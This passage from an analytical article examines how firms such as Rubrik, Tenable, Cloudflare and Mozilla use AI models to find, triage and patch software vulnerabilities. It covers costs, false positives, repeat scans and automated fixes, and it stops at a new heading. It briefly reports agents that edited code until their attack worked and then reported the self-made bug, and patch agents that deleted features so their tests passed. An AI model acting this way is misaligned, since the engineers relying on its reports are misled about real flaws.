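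Rubrik seems to have used its threat model differently at first, since its early scans made no assumptions about where flaws would be. The two approaches are compatible, and Yan and Dattani recommend using a threat model either to narrow a search beforehand or to judge the results of a broad one afterwards. Tenable's approach is cheaper, but Rubrik's is less likely to miss a danger the expert never thought of.

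Before a finding reaches a person at Tenable, it has to come with a reproducible proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw really works. Findings without one go to a separate queue for further checking. This is sensible, because a failed demonstration doesn't prove that the code is safe. For the rest, the team asks four questions:

| Question | What the answer decides |
|---|---|
| Can an outsider reach the flaw? | If not, it joins the backlog |
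| Could an attacker exploit it reliably and with little skill? | If so, it moves up the queue; if the attack needs special tailoring, it waits for the next planned release |
| How much would an attacker gain? | Full control ranks above partial damage or an outage |
| Does it affect a critical asset or cross a trust boundary? | If so, a major ticket becomes an emergency patch |

This is far more specific than anything Rubrik has published about its own checks, but Tenable did not publish counts either. It wrote that validation eliminated "a large fraction" of the raw candidates, and admitted it doesn't know whether the proven flaws are most of the real ones. It also claimed that the harness lets one senior researcher do the work of five, but gave no supporting measurement.

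A second post, Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, describes how eleven experts spent more than 500 hours testing the model on several kinds of security work, including source code scanning. They found that only a fraction of the issues it reported were real exposures. The number of findings and their severity ratings varied by as much as 30% between runs with the same prompt. Tenable concluded that conventional scanners, which give the same results every time, should remain the core of a security program, with the model as an occasional addition.

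### What the scans cost

Tenable published one engineer's usage for June 2026, which was 71 runs over 37 repositories. The runs used about 10.1 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge by, and came to $41,718 at list price.

| Type of use | Tokens (billions) | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing text for reuse (cache writes) | 1.99 | $12.50 | $24,839 |
| Reusing stored text (cache reads) | 7.77 | $1.00 | $7,774 |
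| Text the model wrote | 0.15 | $50.00 | $7,266 |
| Other input | 0.18 | $10.00 | $1,839 |

An agent's context grows with every step as the agent opens files and receives tool results. The harness stores this text so that the model can reuse it cheaply at the next step, but storing it costs 25% more than ordinary input. Storage made up 60% of the bill, so a harness that gives each agent less to read could save a lot of money.

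The average run cost $588, but the median was only about $47, so the cheaper half of the runs accounted for at most about 4% of the total. The most expensive run cost just over $9,000, more than a fifth of the month's bill. A company that tried the harness on a few small services and extrapolated from their cost could badly underestimate the cost of running it on its largest ones.

The total probably understates what the work would have cost at the time. Tenable used the prices for Mythos 5, which customers could not use for most of June because of the US government's order. Most of the runs must therefore have used Mythos Preview, which was more than twice as expensive. At its prices, the same tokens would have cost over $83,000, although Anthropic's usage credits may have covered some or all of that.

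In its second post, Tenable multiplied the month's figure by twelve and warned that continuous use could cost $500,000 a year for each employee. That estimate is too high for a typical member of the team, because this one engineer accounted for about a quarter of the tokens used by all eleven experts, a little over 40 billion in total.

None of these figures includes salaries, and Tenable considers senior engineers' time the tighter limit. Tenable didn't publish a cost per confirmed flaw, which would be more useful to another company than the cost per run. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's main comparison, a confirmed vulnerability cost $1.25 in model fees with GPT-5.5 and $0.22 with Composer-2.5, a cheaper model that found slightly more. They were scanning one modest codebase, and a large company's figures could be very different.

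### How much a repeated scan adds

One scan is not enough, because the same harness finds different flaws in the same code each time. Models generate text partly at random, and a long search involves many random choices. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), if each of the *L* choices in a run has at most a probability *p* of coming out the same way again, the chance that two runs match throughout is at most *p* to the power of *L*. With 500 choices and a 99% chance of repeating each one, that is less than 1%. The findings vary less than this suggests, because two runs can take different routes to the same flaw.

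Most of the remedies recommended there are structural, such as selecting files by fixed rules and limiting how many steps an agent can take. This supports Rubrik's preference for structure over prompts, at least when the goal is consistency.

Tenable found that each pass produced about half as many new issues as the one before, and decided that three passes were enough. At that rate, if the first pass finds 80 issues, the second adds 40 and the third adds 20, for a total of 140. Any number of further passes would add at most 20 more, so the first three find about seven-eighths of what repeated scanning could find. Tenable can't have made three passes over every repository in June, since 71 runs over 37 repositories is an average of fewer than two each.

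The seven-eighths figure is a share of the flaws that harness would ever find. Tenable presented it as a share of all flaws, on the condition that the first run finds half of them, but nobody can tell from the halving pattern whether it does. If the code contained 1,000 flaws and the harness could find only 160, the first three runs would still find 80, 40 and 20 new flaws.

The pattern may also be too optimistic. It would hold if every flaw had an even chance of turning up in each pass, but some flaws are obvious and others turn up only rarely. Wu and colleagues used a small model to scan Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with identical settings. An average run reported 134 suspected flaws, and the ten runs together reported 243, of which only 56 appeared every time. They estimated statistically that their harness could report about 302 in total.

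| Passes | Share found if each pass adds half as many as the last | Pillow: share of the ten-run total | Pillow: share of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| 3 | 88% | 76% | 61% |
| 5 | 97% | 86% | 69% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 100% | 80% |

Three passes look much less complete by this measure. However, Mythos Preview may well be more consistent than the small model IBM used, and nobody confirmed that the Pillow findings were real. Galea Curmi and Wilde's results are closer to Tenable's. Across 24 set-ups, an average run found between 68% and 91% of what two runs found together, compared with 67% under Tenable's rule.

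Many of the extra findings may also be wrong. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) scanned ten small programs five times with each of several set-ups of older Claude models. Findings that Snyk's conventional scanner had also reported usually appeared in all five runs (134 of 158), but 80 of the 161 findings that it had not reported appeared only once. Snyk sells the scanner, and at least one of the extra findings was probably a real flaw that the scanner had missed. But if this pattern holds for Mythos Preview, later passes will produce a higher share of doubtful findings, all of which need checking. Tenable did not say whether it counted new issues before or after validation.

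Repeating a scan can't find flaws in code that the harness never sends to the model. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that its maintainers later disclosed. IBM's harness uses fixed rules to decide which code the model should examine, and those rules selected the code for only five of the 21. Ten runs found four of the five. More runs could have found at most one more, and finding any of the other 16 would have required better rules.

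Changing something between passes may therefore be a better use of money than repeating the same scan. Rubrik did this by giving each new pass a narrower target. Another option is to change the model. The 24 set-ups that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested together found 265 distinct vulnerabilities, but the best set-up found only 160 in two runs. Mythos Preview is the only model Rubrik mentions in its account of the scans.

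## Why Rubrik filtered findings instead of adding reviewers

Repeated scans of a large codebase can produce findings much faster than people can check them. Rubrik's first instinct was to add reviewers. Nithrakashyap wrote that the team then asked how to build a system where "only the right findings reach an engineer", rather than how to review all its findings.

A company mainly needs people if it wants to review every finding, but to send reviewers only the findings worth reviewing, it needs software that first rejects false positives, merges duplicates and sets minor flaws aside. It also has to decide which findings are worth reviewing and accept that the software will sometimes discard a real flaw.

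### A backlog that keeps growing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's scans produce 100 findings a week and its reviewers can check 40. The backlog grows by 60 a week and reaches 600 after ten weeks. At that point, a new finding waits 15 weeks if the reviewers check findings in the order they arrive. They could check the most serious findings first, but they might never get to the least serious ones.

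| Invented example | Findings reaching reviewers each week | Findings they can check each week | Backlog after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 100 | 40 | 600 |
| Twice the reviewers | 100 | 80 | 200 |
| Original team and a filter that removes 70% | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Twice the reviewers, twice the findings | 200 | 80 | 1,200 |
| Original team and the filter, twice the findings | 60 | 40 | 200 |

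The company would need two and a half times its original number of reviewers to stop the backlog from growing. Scanning is easier to expand than reviewing, because a company can buy more model time in a day, while a new reviewer has to learn the code first. Filtering can expand along with the scans, but as the last row shows, if the scans grow enough, more findings will pass the filter than the team can check.

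Automated checking is also far cheaper per finding. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied alarms from a conventional code scanner at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Staff there spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm, while a language model took less than two minutes and cost at most 12 cents.

Those alarms covered three common programming errors. A finding from Mythos Preview can take longer to assess. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he wrote that the project's security team needed "a number of hours" to assess five findings.

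Anthropic engaged six outside security firms to review what its models found in its open-source programme, but findings arrived faster than the firms reviewed them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reported that the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings by 26 August and 6,376 by 2 November, about 140 a week. Over roughly the same period, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings, more than eight for every one the firms reviewed.

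Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged in October that the company was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate". Six firms provide a lot of reviewers, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people they assigned to the work.

Adding reviewers also speeds up only the review stage. Nithrakashyap wrote that at these volumes every later stage becomes a constraint, and each validated issue still needs someone to fix it. Doubling the reviewers would have sent more work to the same engineers. A filter that sets minor flaws aside reduces the work of both reviewing and fixing, provided the company is willing to leave those flaws unfixed for a while.

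### The case for temporary reviewers

Rubrik's findings may have been concentrated in the first scans instead of arriving at a steady 100 a week. The company was using a new tool to scan old code, where flaws had accumulated for years. If the first scans found a large share of those flaws, later scans would mostly find flaws introduced by new code.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first scan leaves 1,000 findings and later scans add 20 a week. A team that checks 40 a week clears the backlog in 50 weeks. If contractors double its capacity, it finishes in about 17 weeks. Hiring works well in this case because the company only has to pay the contractors until the backlog is cleared.

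Mozilla went through such a surge. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the Firefox team fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla had a good automated filter by then but still needed many people, partly because it also chose to fix minor flaws.

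Mozilla expected the surge to pass. Its April announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, argued that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. Curl's experience gives this some support. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. When Mythos Preview then scanned the code, it found about twenty bugs and one vulnerability, and Stenberg wrote that new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find.

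The surge in findings may still outlast a temporary reviewer's contract. Stenberg received further reports from outside researchers while drafting the post. Mozilla kept finding flaws with later models, so each new model may bring another surge. Temporary staff would also have been harder to use at Rubrik than in the invented example. They would have needed to learn the company's trust boundaries before they could judge its findings, and Rubrik would have had to show them unpatched flaws in software that protects its customers' backups.

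A month of scanning is too short to tell a surge of findings from a steady flow, and Rubrik has not reported trying extra reviewers and measuring the result. Nithrakashyap's conclusion that more capacity "was not the fix" is therefore an engineering judgement. It is reasonable for a company that planned to keep scanning, but it does not show that temporary reviewers would have failed. Rubrik could also have used them alongside a filter, since their decisions would have shown where the filter went wrong.

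### What Anthropic's figures show about a "significant reduction"

Rubrik reported a "significant reduction" from findings to "validated, priority issues" but gave no number. The reduction combines validation, which removes findings that are not vulnerabilities, with prioritisation, which sets aside real flaws that can wait. Anthropic's May 2026 figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects make it possible to separate the two effects.

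| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reported by Mythos Preview | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% of candidates |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of those rated high or critical |
| Judged real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |

Most of the 95% drop from 23,019 findings to 1,094 consists of findings that nobody had checked yet. Of the 1,752 findings they checked, reviewers rejected 165 as false and gave another 493 a lower severity. Limiting the queue to confirmed high and critical flaws would therefore remove 38% of the checked findings, and three-quarters of those removed would be real vulnerabilities. Rubrik's reduction may have a similar make-up, in which case it would be a poor measure of how often the model was wrong.

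Anthropic also used the 62.4% rate to predict that the 6,202 findings would yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws. This assumes that the unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same rate as the 1,752 checked ones. Anthropic did not say it had picked those 1,752 at random, and if reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the rate for the rest will probably be lower.

The six outside firms did nearly all the checking, and Anthropic checked a few cases itself. The firms' checks are much better evidence than the model's own rating, even though Anthropic hired the firms.

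But Anthropic defines a real finding broadly. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the true positive rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. A flaw outside a project's threat model can therefore count as a true positive. Rubrik built its own threat model into the harness, presumably to keep such findings from reaching engineers.

The rate has since risen. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed findings (94.2%) as valid. These totals include all severities and several Claude models, so they are not directly comparable with May's. They are comparable with August's, and EconoTimes' figures imply that since then the number of reviewed findings judged invalid fell from 432 to 367, even though the firms reviewed 1,368 more findings. Either reviewers reversed some earlier rejections or Anthropic removed some rejected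 findings from the count.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has also asked how Anthropic's treatment of duplicates and withdrawn findings affects the rate. In its notes on the November update, Anthropic said that removing such findings had lowered three other totals, all counts of reports to maintainers, but it did not explain why rejections fell. The numbers are small, and the rise from about 91% in August to 94.2% is weak evidence that the models improved.

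The security writer Bruce Schneier had already written in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that there was "something fishy" about the data. He objected that Anthropic expected readers to trust figures without details. Outsiders can now check some of the successes on Anthropic's public dashboard, but not the findings that reviewers rejected.

Even if the rates are accurate, they can't be applied to Rubrik, because results vary so much between codebases. For curl, the report produced with Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The project's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour curl already documents, and the last was an ordinary bug.

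Five findings are too few for a reliable rate, and curl is among the most heavily tested programs in the world. But curl also rejected many reports from OSS Scanner, a free scanning service that Anthropic launched in October for open-source projects that choose to join. VulnCheck reported that curl had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the service did not describe vulnerabilities.

Rubrik's code, harness and reviewers differ from those behind Anthropic's rates. Anthropic's 90.6% also covers only findings that the model had rated high or critical, while Rubrik started with all findings. The public ledger doesn't help either because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) pointed out, it omits flaws that partners find in their own software and quietly patch.

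### What Cloudflare's filter removed

Cloudflare's best-known result is the 2,000 bugs it found in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic published that figure in May and added that Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's own post, published four days earlier, gave no count but said the company had scanned more than fifty repositories with harnesses tuned to over-report so that they would miss fewer bugs. Projects written in C and C++, languages that give programmers direct control of memory, produced more false positives than others.

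Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (June 2026) has much fuller figures, but they cover a larger set of repositories and several models. Adding them to the 2,000 bugs, or treating them as a result for Mythos Preview alone, would be misleading.

| Stage at Cloudflare | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the main harness | 20,799 |
| Left after validation | 12,057 |
| Total after adding findings from another harness | 13,841 |
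| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as misfiled or low-risk | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

Before an agent can report a flaw, Cloudflare requires it to state who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw would let them cross. This removes empty findings, such as a warning that someone with permission to change a database can change it. The agent must also supply a test that demonstrates the flaw in the original code. Cloudflare added the test requirement because agents sometimes edited the program until their attack worked, then reported the bug they had created.

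Ordinary software then confirms that the files named in the report exist, and a separate agent, which can't report flaws of its own, tries to disprove the finding. Findings that survive go to a second system, which runs on a different model. It merges duplicates and searches Cloudflare's documentation, tickets and settings to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the live service.

Merging duplicates removed far more findings at this stage than judging them low-risk or misfiled did. This makes lost flaws less of a worry, because a correctly merged duplicate stays on the list under another entry. But if the software mistakes two similar flaws for one, engineers may fix the first and close both.

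Cloudflare also reported that the share of findings rejected at the first validation step fell from 40% to 11%. It credited better context from the stage that maps the code before the search, which fits Rubrik's decision to build context into its harness. However, a validator that had become more lenient would also reject fewer findings, and Cloudflare gave no independent check to rule this out.

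After all this filtering, engineers still had 7,245 findings, an average of 50 for each of the 145 repositories. Ranking findings did more than rejecting them to make the work manageable. In Cloudflare's example of a typical repository with about 30,000 lines of code, 100 findings become 80 distinct bugs, about ten of which are serious enough for fast human review. Rubrik could also call a drop from 100 findings to ten priority issues a significant reduction, even though 70 of the other 90 would be bugs that someone still has to fix.

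Cloudflare described the scans as an isolated research experiment and wrote that the findings do not represent unpatched vulnerabilities in its live service. The 7,245 items also include dependency risks and configuration errors, so the total is a better measure of the work sent to engineers than of the danger to customers.

### How Mozilla counted 271 vulnerabilities

Mozilla's count of 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 is easier to interpret because the team had already fixed all of them. Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The total leaves out false positives, and Mozilla has not published how many candidates its harness rejected, so nobody can calculate a true positive rate.

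Mozilla's earlier AI code audits used older models that only read the code, and they produced too many false positives for wide use. With the new harness, Mozilla assigns each agent a file, tells it there is a bug and asks it to build a test case that triggers the bug. If the agent can't reproduce the problem, the harness can dismiss it. The team tuned this process with the Firefox engineers who were receiving the bug reports, so complaints about bad ones quickly led to changes.

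Mozilla rated the 180 flaws as high severity because they produced certain kinds of memory error, which it usually does without proving that an attacker could exploit them. A single high-severity flaw is normally not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of defence.

Mozilla has good reason to skip that proof, since an engineer who tries to show that a flaw is harmless may be wrong and could have spent the time fixing it. When fixes take fairly little work, a team can avoid much of the triage by fixing everything that looks dangerous. This suits a browser, where many serious flaws cause crashes that software can detect. It would suit Rubrik less well if many of its findings concern permissions, because those flaws don't cause crashes and engineers first have to work out what the program should allow.

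### What a filter can throw away

An engineer who gets a false alarm loses time but can see the mistake, whereas a real flaw that the filter rejects usually goes unnoticed until someone else finds it. A team that looks only at the length of its queue will therefore tend to make the filter too strict.

Du and colleagues measured both kinds of error. Of their 433 Tencent alarms, staff had judged 328 false, and the other 105 were real bugs. The researchers tested several language models alone, several combined with conventional program analysis, and some older machine-learning tools.

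| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept | Alarms left to check (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 with a prompt to reason step by step | 25% | 94% | 345 |
| Claude Opus 4 with program analysis | 94% | 88% | 111 |
| GPT-4o with program analysis | 98% | 75% | 85 |
| LineVul, an older tool | 100% | 0% | 0 |

LineVul produced the shortest list by labelling every alarm false. Its accuracy was still 76%, because 76% of the alarms were false. This extreme case shows that neither a short list nor high accuracy proves that a filter kept the right items.

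A more realistic choice is between the two methods that use program analysis. The GPT-4o version left about 13 fewer false alarms than the Claude version, which would save reviewers two to four hours, but it also threw out about 13 more real bugs. Few security teams would accept that trade, although a team that compared only the number of remaining alarms would prefer the GPT-4o version.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, found a similar drawback in a larger test, which used 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them containing a deliberate vulnerability. Four conventional scanners together flagged more than 92% of the harmless programs. AI agents then reviewed the alarms, and the best set-up reduced that share to 6.3% but wrongly dismissed 314 real flaws, about 22% of the total.

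How well the agents filtered findings depended on the type of flaw. They were good at recognising false alarms about injection, in which a program treats an attacker's input as a command. They had more trouble with cryptography and security policy, where the right answer may depend on rules that aren't in the code. The filter can therefore perform badly in one category even when its overall rate is good.

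Xiong and Zhang got better results on a small set of C and C++ alarms that were too recent to have been in the model's training data. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 95.5% of the false alarms, compared with 36.4% for the same model given a simple prompt. Of the alarms the agent dismissed, 95.5% were false. Most of the gain came from letting the agent move between files and investigate in several steps, and a harness also makes this possible.

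Both studies used models much older and weaker than Mythos Preview, and both filtered alarms from conventional scanners. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but an AI-written finding comes with a plausible explanation, which could make a false one harder to reject. The studies' exact error rates therefore don't apply to Rubrik, which still needs to measure both kinds of error.

Ranking can also lead a team to overlook flaws. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested how well language models decide which known vulnerabilities need urgent action. All tended to exaggerate urgency, much as Mythos Preview overrated severity in Anthropic's open-source work. Gemini made the most correct decisions but also underrated the most vulnerabilities. An underrated flaw may sit at the bottom of a backlog for months, even if an attacker could combine it with others.

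Context built into the harness adds another risk, because a wrong or outdated fact there could make Rubrik's filter reject real flaws in every scan. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that earlier studies of AI triage measured overall performance without separating how a model treats correct evidence from how it treats incorrect evidence.

Nobody can calculate exactly how many flaws a filter misses in a real codebase, because nobody has a complete list of them. Cloudflare therefore claims no figure and watches whether repeated scans keep finding new bugs, which they do. A team can still test its filter on vulnerabilities it has already confirmed, or have people recheck some of the rejected findings. Tencent goes further with its conventional scanner by having a second person review a developer's decision to dismiss an alarm as false. Tenable keeps a separate queue for unproven findings, which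 serves a similar purpose.

Rechecking a small sample of rejected findings could miss many real flaws. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter rejects 900 findings and reviewers recheck 50 of them at random. Even if all 50 prove false, as many as 6% of the rejects, or about 50, could plausibly be real vulnerabilities. Rechecking 300 with the same result would lower that limit to about 1%, but would also take up much of the time the filter was meant to save. Rubrik has not said whether anyone rechecks the findings its harness rejects.

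## Which fixes are automated and which stay with engineers

After a finding passes the filter, Rubrik divides the work of repairing the code between software and engineers. Nithrakashyap wrote that the team was most surprised by how much of its effort went into deciding what not to automate.

### Rubrik's two routes

Rubrik automates repairs for a "deliberate subset" of vulnerability classes, those where it says machine repair is "reliable and well-scoped". A class is a type of mistake, such as a missing length check or an overly generous permission. For other classes, an engineer receives a structured plan and added context, and is responsible for the fix. The engineer can presumably reject the plan.

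Rubrik has not said which classes of fixes it automates, what tests an automated patch must pass, or whether a person approves the patch before release. The last of these matters most. If an engineer approves every automated patch, Rubrik's system resembles products other companies can already buy. If nobody does, Rubrik relies on tests alone to check changes to software that protects its customers' backups. Either way, it has gone further than Tenable, which advises teams not to start with model-written fixes.

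### Why the type of flaw matters

An invented example shows why a company might treat some classes of bugs differently. Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character label but never checks the label's length. An engineer or a model can fix this without changing anything else in the product by adding one line that rejects longer labels, then test the fix with labels of 64 and 65 characters.

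Suppose that support technicians, whose job is to restore backups, can also delete them. Removing that permission may be right, but the company may have granted it so that technicians can erase data at a customer's request. The code looks the same whether the permission is a mistake or intentional, so a model could write a patch that works as intended but is wrong for the product. Someone has to decide what technicians should be able to do, and may prefer to require a second person's approval for deletions.

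In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) measured how much results differ between classes of flaw. A Gemini Flash model wrote five patches for each of 64 known flaws in Java programs. A correct patch had to compile, stop a test attack and pass the project's own tests. Of the 319 usable patches, 79 (24.8%) did all three.

| Class of flaw | Patches | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Endless loop | 40 | 45% |
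| Unsafe handling of XML files | 25 | 40% |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 25 | 20% |
| Attacker's script running in a web page | 30 | 17% |
| Permissions | 20 | 15% |
| Checking of input | 40 | 0% |

Of the patches for permissions flaws, 35% passed the project's tests but left the flaw open to attack, compared with 10.3% of all patches. A company that relied on its ordinary tests would have released the faulty patches.

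The model also did worse on flaws whose human-written fixes were larger, while the length and complexity of the faulty code made no clear difference. This supports Rubrik's preference for well-scoped repairs. The figures for each class of flaw are weak, though. The 20 permissions patches, for example, cover only four flaws, with five patches for each. The model also worked from a single prompt and, unlike a modern agent, could not run the code or try again.

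### The case for automating more

A validated issue remains open to attack until an engineer fixes it, and an attacker with a similar model might find it first. Fixes can take a long time. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to open-source projects by 2 November, it knew of patches for 629. Nithrakashyap agreed that speed matters, writing that human repair "will not keep pace with AI-speed discovery".

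In Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning service, a user clicks "Fix" on a finding to open a session in Claude Code, which helps write the change for a person to review, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*. When the code changes, Claude checks the finding again and marks it fixed if the flaw is gone. Anthropic does not describe a similar check for side effects, so customers need their own tests for those.

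In Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (30 April 2026), one customer reported closing real vulnerabilities "in minutes, not days". Several teams had gone from scan to applied patch in one sitting, which had previously taken days of back-and-forth between security staff and engineers.

Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that customers had used the service's model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day across all customers. The figure is good evidence that companies can fix flaws quickly with AI help, but little evidence of quality, because Anthropic did not report how serious the flaws were, how many suggested patches people rejected or how many accepted ones later proved faulty. It is also no evidence for repair without human approval, since the service requires a person to approve every patch.

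### Repair without people in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, the US military's research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, the largest competition in fully automated repair. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real C and Java programs, and seven teams' systems had about 143 hours to find and patch them without human help.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The 43 patched flaws are 80% of those found and 68% of all those planted, though the announcement gives 68% as the share of identified flaws patched.

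No single system came close to 43 credited patches. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, reports that the system's patches for 42 flaws passed the team's own tests. The organisers gave credit for 31 after inspecting the patches by hand.

*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey) by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of the teams' patches with the points they earned. The figures for five of the seven teams allow a rough test of Nithrakashyap's view that trustworthy automation and maximum automation conflict.

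| Team | Patch accuracy | Points for patches |
|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 100% | 54.3 |
| Team Atlanta (winner) | 83.8% | 171.0 |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% | 100.9 |
| Theori | 31.7% | 101.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% | 68.8 |

Shellphish looks like an example of the conflict. Its system spent five minutes testing each repaired program with automatically generated inputs before submitting the patch. All its patches were correct, but it earned less than a third of the winner's points. But Team Atlanta was both accurate and productive, and the two least accurate teams gained no clear advantage from submitting more freely. Crashes and configuration errors also affected the scores, so the table isn't enough to answer the question.

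The rules were also lenient towards bad patches. A system that got half its submissions on a challenge wrong lost only about 6% of its points there. Releasing bad patches to customers at that rate would hurt a company far more.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two general patching agents, Claude Code and a simpler one, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two experts reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 wrong, along with 26 of the simpler agent's 57. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, but reviewing them took a week of one person's time, so automating only the writing of patches leaves much of the work undone.

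One of the faulty patches would be particularly harmful in backup software. It was meant to stop a malicious archive from writing files outside the intended folder. The agent converted every relative link in the archive, which gives a file's position relative to the link, into an absolute link, which gives a fixed location. If someone then moved the extracted files to another folder or computer, the links could point to the wrong place. The correct patch would have checked the links without changing them.

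The contest results also make it harder to decide by class which repairs to automate. Endless loops had the best results in Al-Maamari's study, but they made up four of the seven Java flaws that neither the finalists nor the two agents could patch. Al-Maamari gave the model the faulty code, while the contest systems had to find it. Endless loops are hard to locate because the program never reaches the kind of crash that points to a line of code. Whether a repair is safe to automate can therefore depend on how precisely the finding locates the fault, as well as on its class.

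### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

Teams usually check a patch by repeating the original attack and running the project's existing tests. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that a patch can pass these checks and still let an attacker reach the flaw by another path. A patch can also stop the attack by making the program reject valid input.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP. PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other was an empty list. PHP's developers corrected the faulty check. A more defensive patch would reject any pair in which either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the defensive one also rejects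 a number paired with a numeral in quotation marks, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only a new test that the developers wrote with their fix catches this error.

The researchers collected 112 such bugs from 84 open-source projects, each with a test the developers added when they fixed it. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the original failure in 90.2% of cases, but only 60.7% of its patches passed the developers' new test. Claude Security's customers used the same model for their first 2,100 patches, although people reviewed those. The projects' older tests caught few bad patches, since at least 94.6% of each model's patches passed them.

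*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 deliberately hard tasks in which the real mistake lies outside the functions named in the crash report. The researchers also moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code, because about a quarter of agents' patches on an earlier benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fixes. A task counted as solved only if the patch stopped many variants of the attack, the patched program passed the project's tests, and its output on ordinary inputs matched that of a correctly repaired version.

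Across 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2% of the crashes and solved 59.2% of the tasks. Raising its spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the share of tasks solved to only 61.5%.

About half of Codex's failed patches added a check near the crash that blocked only some attacks. In other cases, agents deleted the code that crashed. One agent patched a network analysis program by removing the section that extracted details about encrypted connections, which stopped the attack but also removed the feature.

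*ContraFix* (2026) found similar problems in patches from its own repair tool, which ran on the small model GPT-5-mini. Reviewers examined 184 patches that had passed a benchmark's checks. They judged 107 correct and 44 either incomplete or effective only against the supplied attack.

| Study | Model | Patches that passed the basic checks | Share of those that failed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
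| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in Claude Code | 53 | 38% |
| *ContraFix* | GPT-5-mini | 184 | 42% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 33% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 207 | 39% |

The rates are similar partly by chance, because the studies used different tasks and both sets of checks differed. But in every study, about a third or more of the patches that looked successful were not. None of the four tested a Mythos model, which would probably do better. Among older Claude models, Le and colleagues found that the failure rate fell from 43.7% for Sonnet 4.0 to 32.7% for Opus 4.7.

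Stricter testing would catch many of these errors, but a company repairing a new flaw has no correct version to compare its patch with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one on ordinary inputs. This reveals unexpected changes in behaviour, though someone may still have to decide whether a change was part of the fix.

The results are worse for complex, previously unknown flaws, which Rubrik probably leaves to engineers. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26% of AI-written patches fixed the flaw without causing other damage. Correct guidance raised this to 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* quotes the researchers calling a patch without human review "a net-negative by a considerable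 margin".

If these figures are typical, better context alone will not make the hardest repairs safe to automate. They are also a reason for caution about the structured plans on Rubrik's other route. Engineers may be better than a model at noticing a bad plan, but a confident, mistaken diagnosis could still mislead them.

### Engineers make mistakes too

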